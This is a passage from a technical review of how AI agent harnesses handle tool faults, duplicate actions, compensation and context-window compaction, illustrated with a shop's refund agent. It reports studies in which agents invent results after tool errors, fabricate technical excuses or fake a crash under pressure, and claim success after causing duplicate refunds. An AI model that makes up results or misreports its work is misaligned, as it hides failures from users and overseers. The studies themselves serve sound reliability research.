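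Xu then removed parts of the full runtime. Without reconciliation there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the runtime crashed after the action, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. Without the ledger there were also no duplicates, but the runtime recovered in only 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full runtime. In the lamp example, this means the customer has the $85, the shop has no record of it and nobody sends the email.

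The two papers mostly agree, although this result appears to contradict Li's second proof. In the proof, the harness keeps resending with the same key and the service replies with the original result. That reply prevents a second refund and resolves the uncertainty. Xu's runtime doesn't resend an unfinished action. It reports the action as ambiguous until reconciliation settles it, so the action has to stay ambiguous when reconciliation is switched off. The experiment shows that the harness must query again in some way, but not that resending with the same key would fail to get the answer.

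The proof assumes that the harness still has the key. LIMBO injects faults only at the services, so it can't show what happens when the harness crashes and loses the key. Xu's results on the ledger partly cover this case.

Both studies also find that whether an action is repeated depends largely on the receiving service. In a follow-up test with lost and delayed responses, Xu's simpler versions repeated every alert and every ticket update. They never repeated a change to a case's status, because the receiving service checked the old status first and rejected the second attempt. LIMBO's refund tool similarly makes only full refunds and rejects a second one on the same charge.

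Xu's evidence is narrower than the number of trials suggests. All the trials reuse the same 24 cases, and the model responses were recordings, so no model could change a key. The paper is a single-author preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and its data aren't public. In Xu's tests, the full runtime completed about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. It also didn't mark an action as complete without saved evidence, so when Xu made saving that evidence fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

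### Durable logs

A durable log is a record on disk that survives a crash. The harness writes an entry before each action, such as "refund $85, key 7f3a", and another when the result arrives. After a restart, it takes the results of completed steps from the log instead of running them again, and continues from there. Developers call this durable execution. When an agent returns to an earlier point in its work, *AgentRewind* (2026) uses a log in the same way to restore both the tool results and the model's earlier outputs.

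Restoring the outputs matters because a model may not produce the same call twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that after a restore, an agent can generate a slightly different request, which the server treats as new. If a refund's outcome is unknown, the harness should resend the exact call from its log, with the original idempotency key, before calling the model again.

Logging can't eliminate the gap between an action and the entry that records its result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a worker that sends a request, receives a success message and crashes before recording it. After the restart, the log contains only the entry for the request. If the receiving service accepts idempotency keys, the harness can resend the request with the same key without repeating the action. If the worker was sending an email through a service without such keys,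 the log can't show whether the customer received it. The harness could search the sent mail folder, but in LIMBO, for instance, that folder lags by up to two minutes.

An action whose outcome is unknown should still count against the agent's limits. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling agents in companies, never automatically restores the allowance used by such an action. If the shop's agent may refund $1,000 a day, an unresolved refund of $85 leaves it with $915. If the allowance were restored after each timeout, the agent could pay out far more than the shop allows, even though every refund passed the check.

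### Compensation

When a step in a job fails, compensation undoes the steps already finished, usually in reverse order. Database researchers call a job built this way a saga. Suppose the customer wants a new lamp instead of a refund. The agent reserves a lamp, charges $10 for express delivery and tries to book a courier, but no courier is available. The harness refunds the $10 and then releases the lamp.

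To do this, the harness needs the details of each step, such as the reference number of the $10 charge. *SagaLLM* (2025), a system for jobs that involve several agents, saves the inputs and outputs of every step. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM for prompting a language model to find the right undo operation and its inputs, since the model can get either wrong. A developer can avoid some of these mistakes by pairing each tool with its undo operation in code.

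Clean-up can damage things that the current job didn't create. In three of the recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov examined, the agent emptied a shopping cart that had existed before the job began. A harness can prevent this by undoing only the changes logged under the current job.

Unknown outcomes make compensation harder. Suppose the courier booking timed out instead of failing. The harness looks for a booking, finds none and releases the lamp. A minute later the delayed booking goes through, and a courier arrives to collect a parcel that doesn't exist. *KedgeFlow* therefore requires protection against late effects before any compensation starts. The harness also can't simply reserve the lamp again if another agent has already promised it to a different customer.

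Some actions cannot be undone. The shop can email a correction, but the customer has already read the first email. A double charge may overdraw the customer's account before the shop refunds it.

### Holding actions back

Transactional execution tries to avoid the need to undo actions by delaying them until the whole job is ready. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that makes file changes in a separate copy of the workspace and puts outgoing actions, such as emails, in an outbox. When the agent has finished, Cordon checks all the changes together. If they pass, it applies the file changes and sends what is in the outbox. If they fail, it discards everything, and nobody outside is affected. If an agent crashes halfway through writing to a customer, the unfinished email therefore stays in the outbox and is not sent.

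The outbox doesn't help once it starts sending. If the email service times out at that point, the harness still can't tell whether the email was sent. After a crash, Cordon resends an action that has already gone out only if it has evidence from an idempotency key that the earlier attempt didn't complete. Otherwise it leaves the action for an audit or compensation.

Some jobs also need the result of one action before the next can start. The shop's agent isn't allowed to promise money before the refund has gone through, and its email might have to quote the refund's reference number, which the payment service issues only when it pays. The harness can't hold both actions until the end and still write the email correctly. It has to send the refund, find out whether it went through, and only then prepare the email.

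*Atomix* (2026) handles timing more finely by holding an action until the software coordinating the agents can certify that no earlier work on the same resource, such as a customer's account, can still arrive. The coordinator can certify this for its own agents, but for a request already inside an outside payment service, it would need the same limit on delays that makes it safe to check and then retry.

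If an email service offers neither idempotency keys nor a reliable record of sent mail, the shop has to decide in advance whether it would rather risk sending an email twice or not at all. A second apology for a broken lamp is a small nuisance, so the harness can resend the apology after a timeout. For a payment demand or a recall notice to every customer, it would be better to stop and have someone ask the email company what it sent.

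## What agents do after a reported fault

When a call to the payment service fails, the service often returns an error, which the harness passes to the model as the tool's result. The model can then repeat the call, change it, try another tool, ask someone, give up or make up a result.

How an agent should respond depends on the error. If the refund tool returns "service temporarily unavailable", a retry may work. If it returns "amount must be a number", the agent has to correct the call. If it returns "this account may not issue refunds", no call will help, and the agent should tell the staff. The model receives each of these errors as a line of text in a long history.

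### How to test agents with injected faults

Real faults are too irregular for a fair comparison of agents, so researchers cause their own. In fault injection, a program that sits between the agent and its tools deliberately makes some calls fail. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built MCP-Injector for tools that agents reach through the MCP standard. It intercepts each call, decides whether to interfere and logs what it did. It can return an error, delay the response, withhold it forever or change its contents. (AgentChaos works on the other connection, between the harness and the model.)

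To check whether the injector itself disturbed the agent, Iannillo and colleagues ran every task without the injector, with it passing everything through unchanged, and with it injecting faults. The first two conditions gave similar scores, so the faults caused the losses in the third.

A fair test also gives every agent the same faults. This is difficult when faults occur at random, because an agent that makes more calls encounters more of them. With MCP-Injector, one agent framework encountered 8.6 faults per run on average, and the other two encountered 2.3 and 1.8. ToolMaze, the benchmark in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by fixing in advance where in each task a tool fails and what it returns. If the agent can choose among several tools at that point, the fault affects whichever one it picks first, and the others keep working.

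Finally, the faults should differ in how long they last, because an agent that always retries would score very well on a test with only temporary errors and very badly on one with only permanent errors. An agent should get credit for reporting that a permanent fault makes the task impossible.

### When every tool stays broken

Iannillo and colleagues tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks. They ran 25 tasks three times under each of the three conditions for every pairing of model and framework, for a total of 1,350 runs. To choose a realistic mix of faults, they classified 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source MCP projects. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 10.

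With faults, the average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23, although the agents still returned an answer in 93% of runs. The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, but that estimate is imprecise, so the larger model could be somewhat more or less tolerant of faults.

The score fell partly because agents reacted badly and partly because no agent could have completed some of the tasks. About 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, partly because people rarely file bug reports about errors that go away. A permanent fault affected every later call in the run, whichever tool the agent chose. In roughly two thirds of the draws, every tool therefore returned an error from the first call onwards. The best an agent could do then was report the problem, but the judge could give that a zero. One agent explained that it couldn't use its map search and offered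 to try a different approach, and it scored 0 in every category.

The agents' next actions are more informative. The table gives the share of faulty calls after which the agent did each of the following:

| Framework | Called a different tool | Called the same tool again | Made no further calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench's planner | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| LangChain | 33% | 24% | 44% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 33% | 18% | 49% |

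The same two models ran in all three frameworks, so much of the difference probably comes from the harness. MCP-Bench's planner prompts the model for a new list of tool calls each round, which makes switching easy. The other two frameworks end the job as soon as the model writes text without a tool call.

The researchers also read some of the larger model's reasoning in the planner. The model never worked out in these passages whether an error was temporary or permanent. It usually guessed that it had formatted the call wrongly, then tried a variation or a related tool. In one run, it called the same failing tool 12 times in a row. In a LangChain run, the model wrote that it might lack permission and "could stop", but it kept trying until it ran out of turns.

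### Temporary errors and dead ends

MCP-Injector's results provide almost no evidence about temporary errors, since only 9 of the 1,905 faults it delivered were temporary or intermittent. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested temporary errors with two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks. Success depended on the final state, such as whether a flight reservation had the status "confirmed", not on how convincing the agent's answer was.

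Of the 1,280 runs, 320 compared types of fault, with 80 runs for each. Agents succeeded in 79 runs with timeouts, 78 with partial responses, 75 with rate limits and 77 with a mixture. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but agents succeeded in only four fewer runs with rate limits than with timeouts. If the two were equally harmful, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

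The timeouts were also easier to handle than real ones. According to the published procedure, the injector returns the timeout message without running the tool, so a retry can't book a second flight. An agent that repeats every timed-out call does well in this test but would create duplicates in LIMBO. The 79 successes therefore don't show that an agent handles timed-out payments safely.

ToolMaze covers newer models. It has 400 tasks, and Zhu and colleagues gave nine models each task with and without faults. They also compared an ordinary prompt with one that prepares the model for tool failures. These are the shares of tasks that two of the models solved:

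| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With failure prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With failure prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 76% | 71% | 69% |
| Error on the first call only | 49% | 76% | 60% | 65% |
| Error on every call to that tool | 27% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| Wrong data on the first call only | 6% | 28% | 7% | 43% |
| Wrong data on every call to that tool | 6% | 25% | 9% | 34% |

An agent can recover from a temporary error by repeating the same call. Claude lost 28 points to such errors with the ordinary prompt, but almost none with the prompt that prepared it for failures. It was evidently able to recover, but often didn't without that preparation.

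Permanent errors are harder because the agent has to find another route through its tools, or stop if there is none. Both models stayed far below their fault-free results even with the better prompt. Zhu and colleagues conclude that prompting doesn't solve replanning. Their figures support this much more for permanent errors than for temporary ones.

In the last two rows, the tool returns false data and no error. With the ordinary prompt, both models solved fewer than 10% of tasks, compared with 27% to 60% when the tool returned an error. Even a crude error message is much more useful to an agent than a plausible wrong answer.

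### Where the error appears

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether 13 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, act differently on the same error depending on how it reaches them. When a temporary error appeared in the tool's result, as it does in most harnesses, five of the first six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases.

The researchers then added one sentence for each kind of error. For a temporary error it was "This is a temporary failure. Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." For a call with a bad argument, the sentence told the model to use the corrected value. For an error the agent couldn't fix, it told the model to inform the user. They placed the sentence in one of several positions:

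- at the end of the tool's result
- in a note that replaced the failed call, which they deleted from the history
- in a note in a new user message after the failed call, which stayed in the history

Replacing the failed call in the history with a note worked well for most models but badly for Llama. With the original history, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases after an error it couldn't fix, but with the replacement it stopped in only 2%. When the researchers kept the call and put the note in a new message, it stopped every time. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B called a tool in all 60 cases even when the note included "Do not call any tool again".

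Adding the new message after an intact history worked best overall, but nearly all of its advantage over deletion came from the two Llama models. On 30 failure points from real coding sessions, it raised the share of correct next actions by 34 points compared with leaving the error untouched, to 56% for one model and 58% for another.

To use this in practice, software has to recognize the kind of error by itself. Woo and colleagues built a detector into the program that runs the model and tested it on ToolMaze's reported errors. Success rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. The detector chose the right sentence for 30% of the errors, the wrong one for 4% and none for the rest. On a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, the detector made no measurable difference.

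A harness given the identity of each injected fault scored a further 17 to 19 points higher on ToolMaze, even though it put its advice in the tool's result, the weaker position. This suggests that correct information about the error matters more than where it is placed, although the two set-ups differ in several ways.

### Invented results

Making up a result is the most serious reaction to an error because it hides the failure. If a refund tool denies access and the agent tells the customer that $85 is on its way, the case looks finished. By comparison, useless retries waste tokens, and an agent that gives up leaves an open case for somebody to find.

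Woo and colleagues tested a coding agent, Qwen Code, that had to fetch data from a service and write a result file. When the service refused access, the agent wrote a file anyway in two of six runs with Qwen3-8B and three of six with Qwen3-32B. It had no data, so it must have invented the contents. With the added notes, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a file. The test covered only one agent and six tasks, but an instruction to tell the user what happened is easy to add.

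Agents also invent results when nothing has failed. Iannillo and colleagues counted runs in which the answer seemed to fulfil the task but showed little sign of proper tool use. They found 27 among the 450 runs with faults and 21 among the 450 with the harmless injector. Without the fault-free runs, a reader might have blamed the faults for all 27. In one run, an agent did unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. It had never called the converter, so no fault could have reached it.

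The agent's own account is a poor way to find such cases. In *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a benchmark of scientific jobs, 90% of passing runs ended with language that suggested completion, but so did 61% of the runs that scored below 50. Errors in the log don't identify the bad runs either, because agents often recover from errors in good runs. At least one tool error occurred in 94% of Claude Code's passing runs and 81% of its other runs. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, also confirmed four cases of mishandled errors or false claims of success.

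### Do strict rules cause fabrication?

Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, argue that guardrails, the rules and checks that limit an agent, make invented excuses more likely. Their example is a bank's agent that must stay in character, may not disclose certain data and may not send the customer elsewhere. If the bank's systems fail, no permitted answer is both helpful and true, and the agent invents an excuse.

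The idea came from a test of a banking agent running on GPT-4o. A user threatened that the connection to the model would "die" unless the agent gave him information, and the agent replied three times with what looked like a Python error. When the user offered to verify his identity, the agent carried on normally. Rodríguez and colleagues state that no such error existed in the system, so the model must have faked a crash.

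This incident is weak evidence. The text has the same form as the error that Tenacity, a widely used Python retry library, raises when its attempts run out, so the harness might have produced it, for example after a content filter rejected the threatening message. But the printed memory addresses contain the letter "w", which a real address can't, so the text could also have been fabricated or miscopied. Only the harness's logs could show where it came from, and the paper doesn't include them. No fake crash appeared in the controlled experiments.

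Those experiments also used GPT-4o. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer, and a rule blocked the customer's main request, such as seeing a bill. The researchers increased the pressure in nine levels, numbered 0 to 8, by adding instructions that removed one honest way out after another. They found no fabrications in 420 turns at levels 0 to 4, but found them in 8 of 60 turns at level 5 and 29 of 60 at level 7. In eight further sessions of 60 turns, half at level 5 and half at level 7, the agent fabricated in six. For example, it blamed a slow "hand-off" to a billing module that its prompt didn't mention.

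The results show that GPT-4o can invent technical excuses under heavy pressure, but they don't show that ordinary guardrails and faults are enough to produce them. No system failed in these experiments. The prompt described a screen that was still loading and, at level 7, included fragments of error codes.

The prompts also encouraged fabrication directly. Level 2 permitted plausible explanations, level 3 hinted at suitable strategies, and level 7 supplied examples. Each level adds to the ones before it, so the level 5 prompt included both the permission and the hints. The experiment can't separate their effect from that of the guardrails.

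The lower levels even count against the broad claim. The rule that blocked the request was in force there too, and it rejected the agent's attempts 120 times. The agent still had honest ways out, such as dropping its role or referring the customer to another department, and it used them. (The count of zero is slightly generous. At level 4 the agent cited "audit restrictions" that didn't exist, which the paper treats as fabrication at level 5.)

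The compliance officer, one of the five bank roles, didn't fabricate at level 5, apparently because phrases like "I am not authorised to comment" suited the role. This supports a narrower explanation, that fabrication seems to depend on whether the agent is allowed to admit it can't help. A shop that instructs its agent never to mention technical problems and always to resolve the complaint rules out that admission. It could add one permitted answer for failures: "I can't confirm your refund at the moment, so I've passed your case to a colleague."

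Researchers could test the original claim by making the payment service fail in half of a set of otherwise identical runs. Within each half, they could allow half of the agents to admit a failure and forbid the rest. If guardrails and faults together cause fabrication, false statements should be most common where the service fails and the agent is forbidden to say so.

In another experiment in the paper, the researchers inserted the customer's real balance at different points in the conversation to test whether correct information stops the fabrication. The model used the balance when it hadn't yet made anything up, but ignored it after inventing several excuses. There were only six trials, each under different conditions, so this is only weak evidence for correcting the agent early.

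### Which models the results cover

Most of this evidence comes from small or older models. Iannillo and colleagues used two open models from one family, Woo and colleagues used open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the other two controlled studies relied on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. ToolMaze, which tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, comes closest to current systems. It doesn't include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which Li tested in LIMBO.

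Agents' failure to retry a call after a temporary error is the weakness most likely to have shrunk, since a better prompt was enough to remove it in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents may improve more slowly at finding another route after a permanent error. Zhu and colleagues estimate that fault tolerance rises with model scale 3.66 times more slowly than ordinary task performance. Across ToolMaze's four kinds of fault, GPT-5.5 averaged 31% with the ordinary prompt and 44% with the failure prompt, compared with 70% without faults.

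There is too little evidence to judge how often the newest models make up a result after a tool reports an error, because none of these studies measured it. In LIMBO, agents usually reported success after causing a duplicate, which gives some reason for caution, but in most of those cases they probably hadn't detected the duplicate.

Some of the problem doesn't depend on the model. If an error message doesn't indicate whether a refund went through, even a perfect model can't tell from the message.

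### What an error message should contain

An agent that receives "Error 500" has to guess why the call failed, whether a retry could work and whether the action took effect. A wrong guess about whether it took effect can cost money. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, list three mistakes an agent can make when the outcome is unknown. It can repeat a payment that went through, carry on as if a failed one had succeeded, or undo one that never happened, for example by refunding a $10 delivery charge that the shop never took.

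The experiments suggest what a useful message would include:

| Part of the message | Example | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of error | "Temporary", "wrong argument", "no permission" | The harness that knew the kind of fault did best in Woo and colleagues' ToolMaze runs |
| Outcome | "No money has moved", or "The refund may have gone through" | It prevents the three mistakes that Trofimov and Novikov list |
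| Retry | "Try again in 20 seconds", or "Do not repeat this call" | Models often fail to repeat a call when they should, or repeat it when they shouldn't |
| Correction or alternative | "The amount must be a number, such as 85" | The model otherwise tends to guess at formatting mistakes |
| What to tell the user | "Explain that you could not issue the refund" | The coding agent stopped inventing files when its notes included such an instruction |

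The kind of error and its outcome need separate entries because a temporary error can occur before or after money is transferred. The sentence Woo and colleagues used for temporary errors is fine for an order look-up but dangerous for a refund. They didn't measure side effects, and they recommend limiting such advice to calls that only read data or are safe to repeat.

For the $85 refund that timed out, the harness could return this:

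> No confirmation of the $85 refund arrived within 30 seconds. The money may already have been sent. Do not request another refund. The harness will resend this request with its original key. Tell the customer that we are checking the refund.

Tools rarely supply this much. Woo and colleagues cite an audit of MCP servers in which the error fields flagged 18 of 21 deliberately caused failures but never gave a cause or a remedy. MCP also has standard fields for describing how a tool behaves. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry and found that many have these fields filled in. But the fields give only rough hints, and they can't fully express any of the information or control needed to prevent the mistakes that Trofimov and Novikov catalogue.

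Successful calls should also return some of this information. In an example from the same paper, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but the total is €100 over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, then finds that the flight is non-refundable. If the flight tool had disclosed this before the booking, the agent could have checked the hotel's price first.

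Until tools provide such details, the shop's developer has to write the messages in the harness. That is manageable for three tools, because the developer can look up which errors the payment service returns before it moves money and which it can return afterwards. If the documentation doesn't make this clear, the message should report the outcome as unknown.

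## Running out of context window

A detailed error message helps the agent, but like everything in a request, it takes up room in the context window. If the job runs long enough, the window fills up, and the harness has to leave something out or stop.

### What counts towards the limit

According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the instructions, the tool definitions and every message count towards the context window, including tool results, images and documents. The model's output and reasoning count too. Cached text doesn't count towards Anthropic's input rate limit, but it takes up its full length in the window. The harness can't trim the reasoning behind a tool call to save space, because it has to return that reasoning unmodified with the tool's result. Anthropic's interface returns an error if anything has changed.

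Suppose the refund agent uses a model with a window of 200,000 tokens:

| Part | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Instructions and tool definitions | 20,000 |
| Reserve for the next answer, including reasoning | 32,000 |
| Room for history | 148,000 |

If each turn adds 3,000 tokens, the history has room for 49 turns. At four turns per complaint, the agent runs out of room during the thirteenth of its fifty complaints. One 60,000-token log file would take up as much space as 20 turns.

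In May 2026, Anthropic warned that tool definitions can fill a Claude Code subagent's context window before its first turn, because subagents inherit every MCP tool definition from the main session.

*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) puts the context windows of current frontier models at 100,000 to 1 million tokens. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 have 1-million-token windows, with no surcharge for long requests, according to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*.

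With a million-token window, the refund agent has room for 316 turns instead of 49, but the cost rises faster than the number of turns because every request repeats the history. The 49 turns send about 4.5 million input tokens in total, and the 316 turns send about 156 million. At Opus 4.6's price of $5 per million input tokens, without caching, the input costs $23 for 49 turns and $778 for 316. A larger window for the agent also doesn't help a safety classifier that has to read the same conversation in a smaller window.

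### What the harness can do at the limit

| Response | What happens to the history | Risk for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hard error | Nothing, but the request fails | The job stops, perhaps between the refund and the email |
| Drop the oldest messages | The earliest turns disappear | The customer's original complaint is missing |
| Clear old tool results | A short placeholder replaces each result | A reference number disappears with its result |
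| Write notes to files | Details move to disk | The agent fails to write down or look up the right detail |
| Compaction | A summary replaces the older turns | The summary omits or distorts something |

*Claude model error after short use*, a thread on Google's developer forum, describes an agent that sent 211,606 tokens to a Claude model with a maximum of 200,000. The API returned a 400 error, and the agent stopped. Such a failure is at least easy to notice. Models before Claude 3.7 Sonnet could silently cut the conversation to fit, according to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*.

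Dropping the oldest messages suits a chat that has moved on to another topic, and Anthropic mentions it as an option for chat interfaces. An agent's oldest message usually contains its task, so the harness has to keep that message. If the harness drops one old turn for every new one, the start of the history changes with each request, so the provider can't reuse its cached work on the rest. Dropping many turns at once avoids most of that loss.

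Clearing old tool results works well for things the agent can fetch again, such as the log file. The harness should leave a placeholder for each cleared result, because the provider rejects a tool call without a result. According to Anthropic, Claude Code similarly removes images or documents and retries when they push a request over the API's separate 32-megabyte limit.

Notes in a file keep exact details, but the agent has to recognize when it needs them. Some systems automate this. Cim and colleagues describe MemGPT, which stores the conversation outside the window and retrieves relevant parts on demand, though each look-up adds a delay. A harness can also combine notes with compaction. On some paid plans, Claude's chat app summarizes earlier messages near the limit but keeps the full history for Claude to consult, according to Anthropic's *Understand Claude error messages*.

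### The compaction algorithm

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents to work with compaction and describes the procedure exactly. Let *C* be the window size, |*h*| the length of the history with its instructions, and *T* the threshold.

1. The harness starts compaction when *C* − |*h*| < *T*. In the experiments, *T* was 10,240 tokens, which was also the limit on a single response.
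2. It adds a request for a summary to the end of the history. The request lists what the summary should include, such as the user's requests, errors, decisions and pending tasks, and asks for exact commands and error messages where they matter.
3. The model writes the summary.
4. The harness builds a new context from the system instructions, the summary and the last *k* turns, word for word. Normally *k* is 2, but the harness uses fewer turns if they don't fit.
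5. The agent continues from the new context.

The algorithm treats each tool call and its result as one unit, which prevents the 400 error that separating them would cause. But the new context has no separate place for the user's original message, so anything the summary omits from that message is lost, which can include a standing constraint.

For the refund agent, a 3,000-token summary would produce a new context of 29,000 tokens: 20,000 for instructions and tools, 3,000 for the summary and 6,000 for the last two turns. With 32,000 tokens still held in reserve, the agent could work for another 46 turns. If one of the last two turns contained the 60,000-token log file, the new context would be 86,000 tokens, leaving room for only 27 more turns.

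Claude Code also normally summarizes the oldest exchanges and keeps the newest. It can start this compaction well before the window is full. Anthropic's example is a model with a 1-million-token window and a compaction limit of 200,000 tokens.

### When compaction fails

The summary request contains the history, so it also needs free space. Suppose the refund agent's requests have reached 150,000 tokens. The remaining 50,000 are above the 32,000-token threshold, so the harness doesn't compact. The agent then opens the log file, and the total rises to 210,000. The next request doesn't fit, and neither does a request to summarize the whole history. The harness can prevent this by measuring each tool result before adding it. If a result is too long, the harness can save it to a file and give the model the file's location, so that the agent can read it in pieces.

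In May 2026, Anthropic's advice for a conversation too full to compact was to step back several turns, which removes the latest messages, and try again. This is fine if those messages were only about code. But if they include a refund the agent issued, the conversation no longer contains a record of it, and the agent may issue it again.

If Claude Code can't summarize any complete exchange, as a last resort it now keeps the user's latest prompt word for word and summarizes everything before it. If the conversation doesn't end with a user prompt, it summarizes the whole conversation.

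Neither helps if the conversation is a single oversized exchange, such as one prompt with an enormous pasted document, because there are no earlier turns to summarize. Claude Code then skips compaction and reports whether the conversation or the instructions, tools and attachments take up most of the space, and someone has to start again with less material.

Compaction can also fail for reasons unrelated to length. It needs a working model, so an outage or an expired login can stop it just when the agent has no room to continue. The harness must also detect that the window is full. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service words its length error differently from Anthropic's own API, and before version 2.1.217 Claude Code didn't detect the Bedrock version, so automatic compaction never started after that error.

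Lowering the output limit to fit a request into the context window can lead to a truncated answer. Suppose a request contains 185,000 tokens of input and reserves 32,000 for the answer. The total exceeds a 200,000-token window by 17,000, so the provider rejects the request. Claude Code retries with a smaller output limit, which can be at most 15,000 here. A refund call needs only a few hundred tokens, but reasoning counts as output, and a difficult case could use up the limit before the model writes the call. The harness then receives a truncated answer, and raising the limit can't fix it because the request would exceed the window again.

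According to Anthropic, Claude Code before version 2.1.218 could keep resending a reduced request that still didn't fit in the context window until it ran out of retries. A developer can avoid this by setting a minimum output allowance for the job and compacting the context as soon as less than that remains.

### Compaction in the middle of an action

Keeping a tool call together with its result doesn't keep a whole action together. Suppose the customer wants a new lamp, and the agent takes five turns:

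1. It reserves a lamp.
2. It charges $10 for express delivery.
3. It checks the customer's address.
4. It looks up the available couriers.
5. It tries to book a courier, and the booking fails.

The harness now compacts the history into a summary and keeps the last two turns. The summary might record that the agent charged for express delivery but leave out the reference number the agent needs to refund the $10.

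A summary can also misstate what happened. Li and colleagues found three recurring faults in poor summaries: a wrong diagnosis of an error, an outdated account of the current state, and a premature claim that the work was finished. In one run, the summary listed an old database failure as current, although a later test had passed, so the agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task. In the shop, a summary might include a refund that timed out but omit the later look-up that found the refund, and the agent could then refund the customer twice.

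After compaction, the agent in Li and colleagues' system receives a message to continue without asking further questions. This suits a coding test where nobody is there to answer, but it would be poor advice for an agent that can no longer tell whether it has paid a customer.

The harness can copy the entries for unfinished actions from its durable log into the new context, so it doesn't need to rely on the summary for these details. It can also delay compaction until the current action is complete. Five turns of 3,000 tokens need 15,000 tokens, so the shop would have to raise its threshold from 32,000 to 47,000 to leave enough room.

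### How much the summary keeps

Cim and colleagues measured compaction with four open models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. The histories came from HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and LoCoMo, a set of long conversations. These are average summary lengths across the models and both sets:

| Length of history (tokens) | Length of summary (tokens) | Summary as share of history |
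|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 981 | 48% |
| 8,192 | 1,297 | 16% |
| 32,768 | 1,391 | 4.2% |
| 98,304 | 3,015 | 3.1% |

The history grew 48-fold, but the summary only tripled. A repetitive log can shrink a great deal without losing much, so the summary didn't necessarily lose 97% of the useful information. But a history full of order numbers and amounts can't be shortened as much without losing details that matter.

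In Cim and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120B reduced about 96,000 tokens of HotpotQA history to 0.79% of the original length when prompted for a concise summary, and to 4.16% when prompted for a very detailed one. This fivefold difference doesn't fit well with their conclusion that instructions about length make little difference, though even the longer summary left out most of the text.

The summaries also varied from one attempt to the next. The researchers summarized the same history ten times with the same prompt. The standard deviation of the summaries' length was 20% to 34% of the average for a 4,000-token history, depending on the model, and 43% to 172% for a 96,000-token history. The content also varied more with the longer history, as similarity scores were lower for all four models. A developer who tests compaction once on a long history therefore learns little about what the next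 summary will omit.

Compaction also takes time, often tens of seconds per summary. When it started at 16,000 tokens, the agents compacted 15 times per run, which took 51% of the total time with gpt-oss-20B and 62% with Llama-3.1-8B. At 96,000 tokens, they compacted only twice, which took 9% and 15%.

The paper proposes splitting the history into blocks and summarizing them in parallel. Each request includes the history up to the end of its block, but the model summarizes only that block. With blocks of 2,000 tokens and a very detailed prompt, the summaries from gpt-oss-120B added up to about half the original length. Smaller blocks led to more correct answers afterwards, but they also produced longer summaries, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from working in blocks and how much from keeping more text.

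Parallel compaction didn't reliably save time. Across the four models, two sets and four block sizes, the whole run was faster than with ordinary compaction in only 14 of 32 comparisons, partly because the models usually had more summary text to write. The method is better suited to a team that wants to keep more detail than to one that wants faster replies.

### How summary quality affects success

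Li and colleagues tested how the summary affects an agent's results by changing only the model that wrote it. The agent always ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, and tried to fix 200 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. It solved 49.0% of them with summaries from Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5% with summaries from GLM-4.7-Flash itself and 55.5% with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B. The best result was 13 bugs ahead of the worst. A team could therefore improve an agent's results by using a stronger model only for the summaries.

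Compaction doesn't always beat stopping at the limit. These are the shares of tasks that GLM-4.7-Flash solved with a window of 64,000 tokens, before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests work on a computer's command line:

| Model | SWE-bench, no compaction | SWE-bench, compaction | Terminal-Bench, no compaction | Terminal-Bench, compaction |
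|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.3% | 50.5% | 14.6% | 13.5% |
| After ordinary training | 52.5% | 48.2% | 16.9% | 12.4% |

Ordinary training improved the agent within a single window but made it worse at continuing from a summary. CompactionRL includes compaction in training and rewards both actions and summaries based on whether the task succeeds. It raised the two scores with compaction to 56.0% and 20.2%. With a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, it raised them from 59.8% to 66.4% and from 21.3% to 26.2%.

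Better summaries seem to explain only part of this gain. When the researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air with compaction but left the summaries out of the reward, it still reached 64.5% on SWE-bench. On Terminal-Bench it reached only 21.7%, so training the summaries mattered more there. They also had Claude Opus 5 grade summaries from 0 to 5, and the average was only slightly higher after CompactionRL (3.52) than after ordinary training (3.30).

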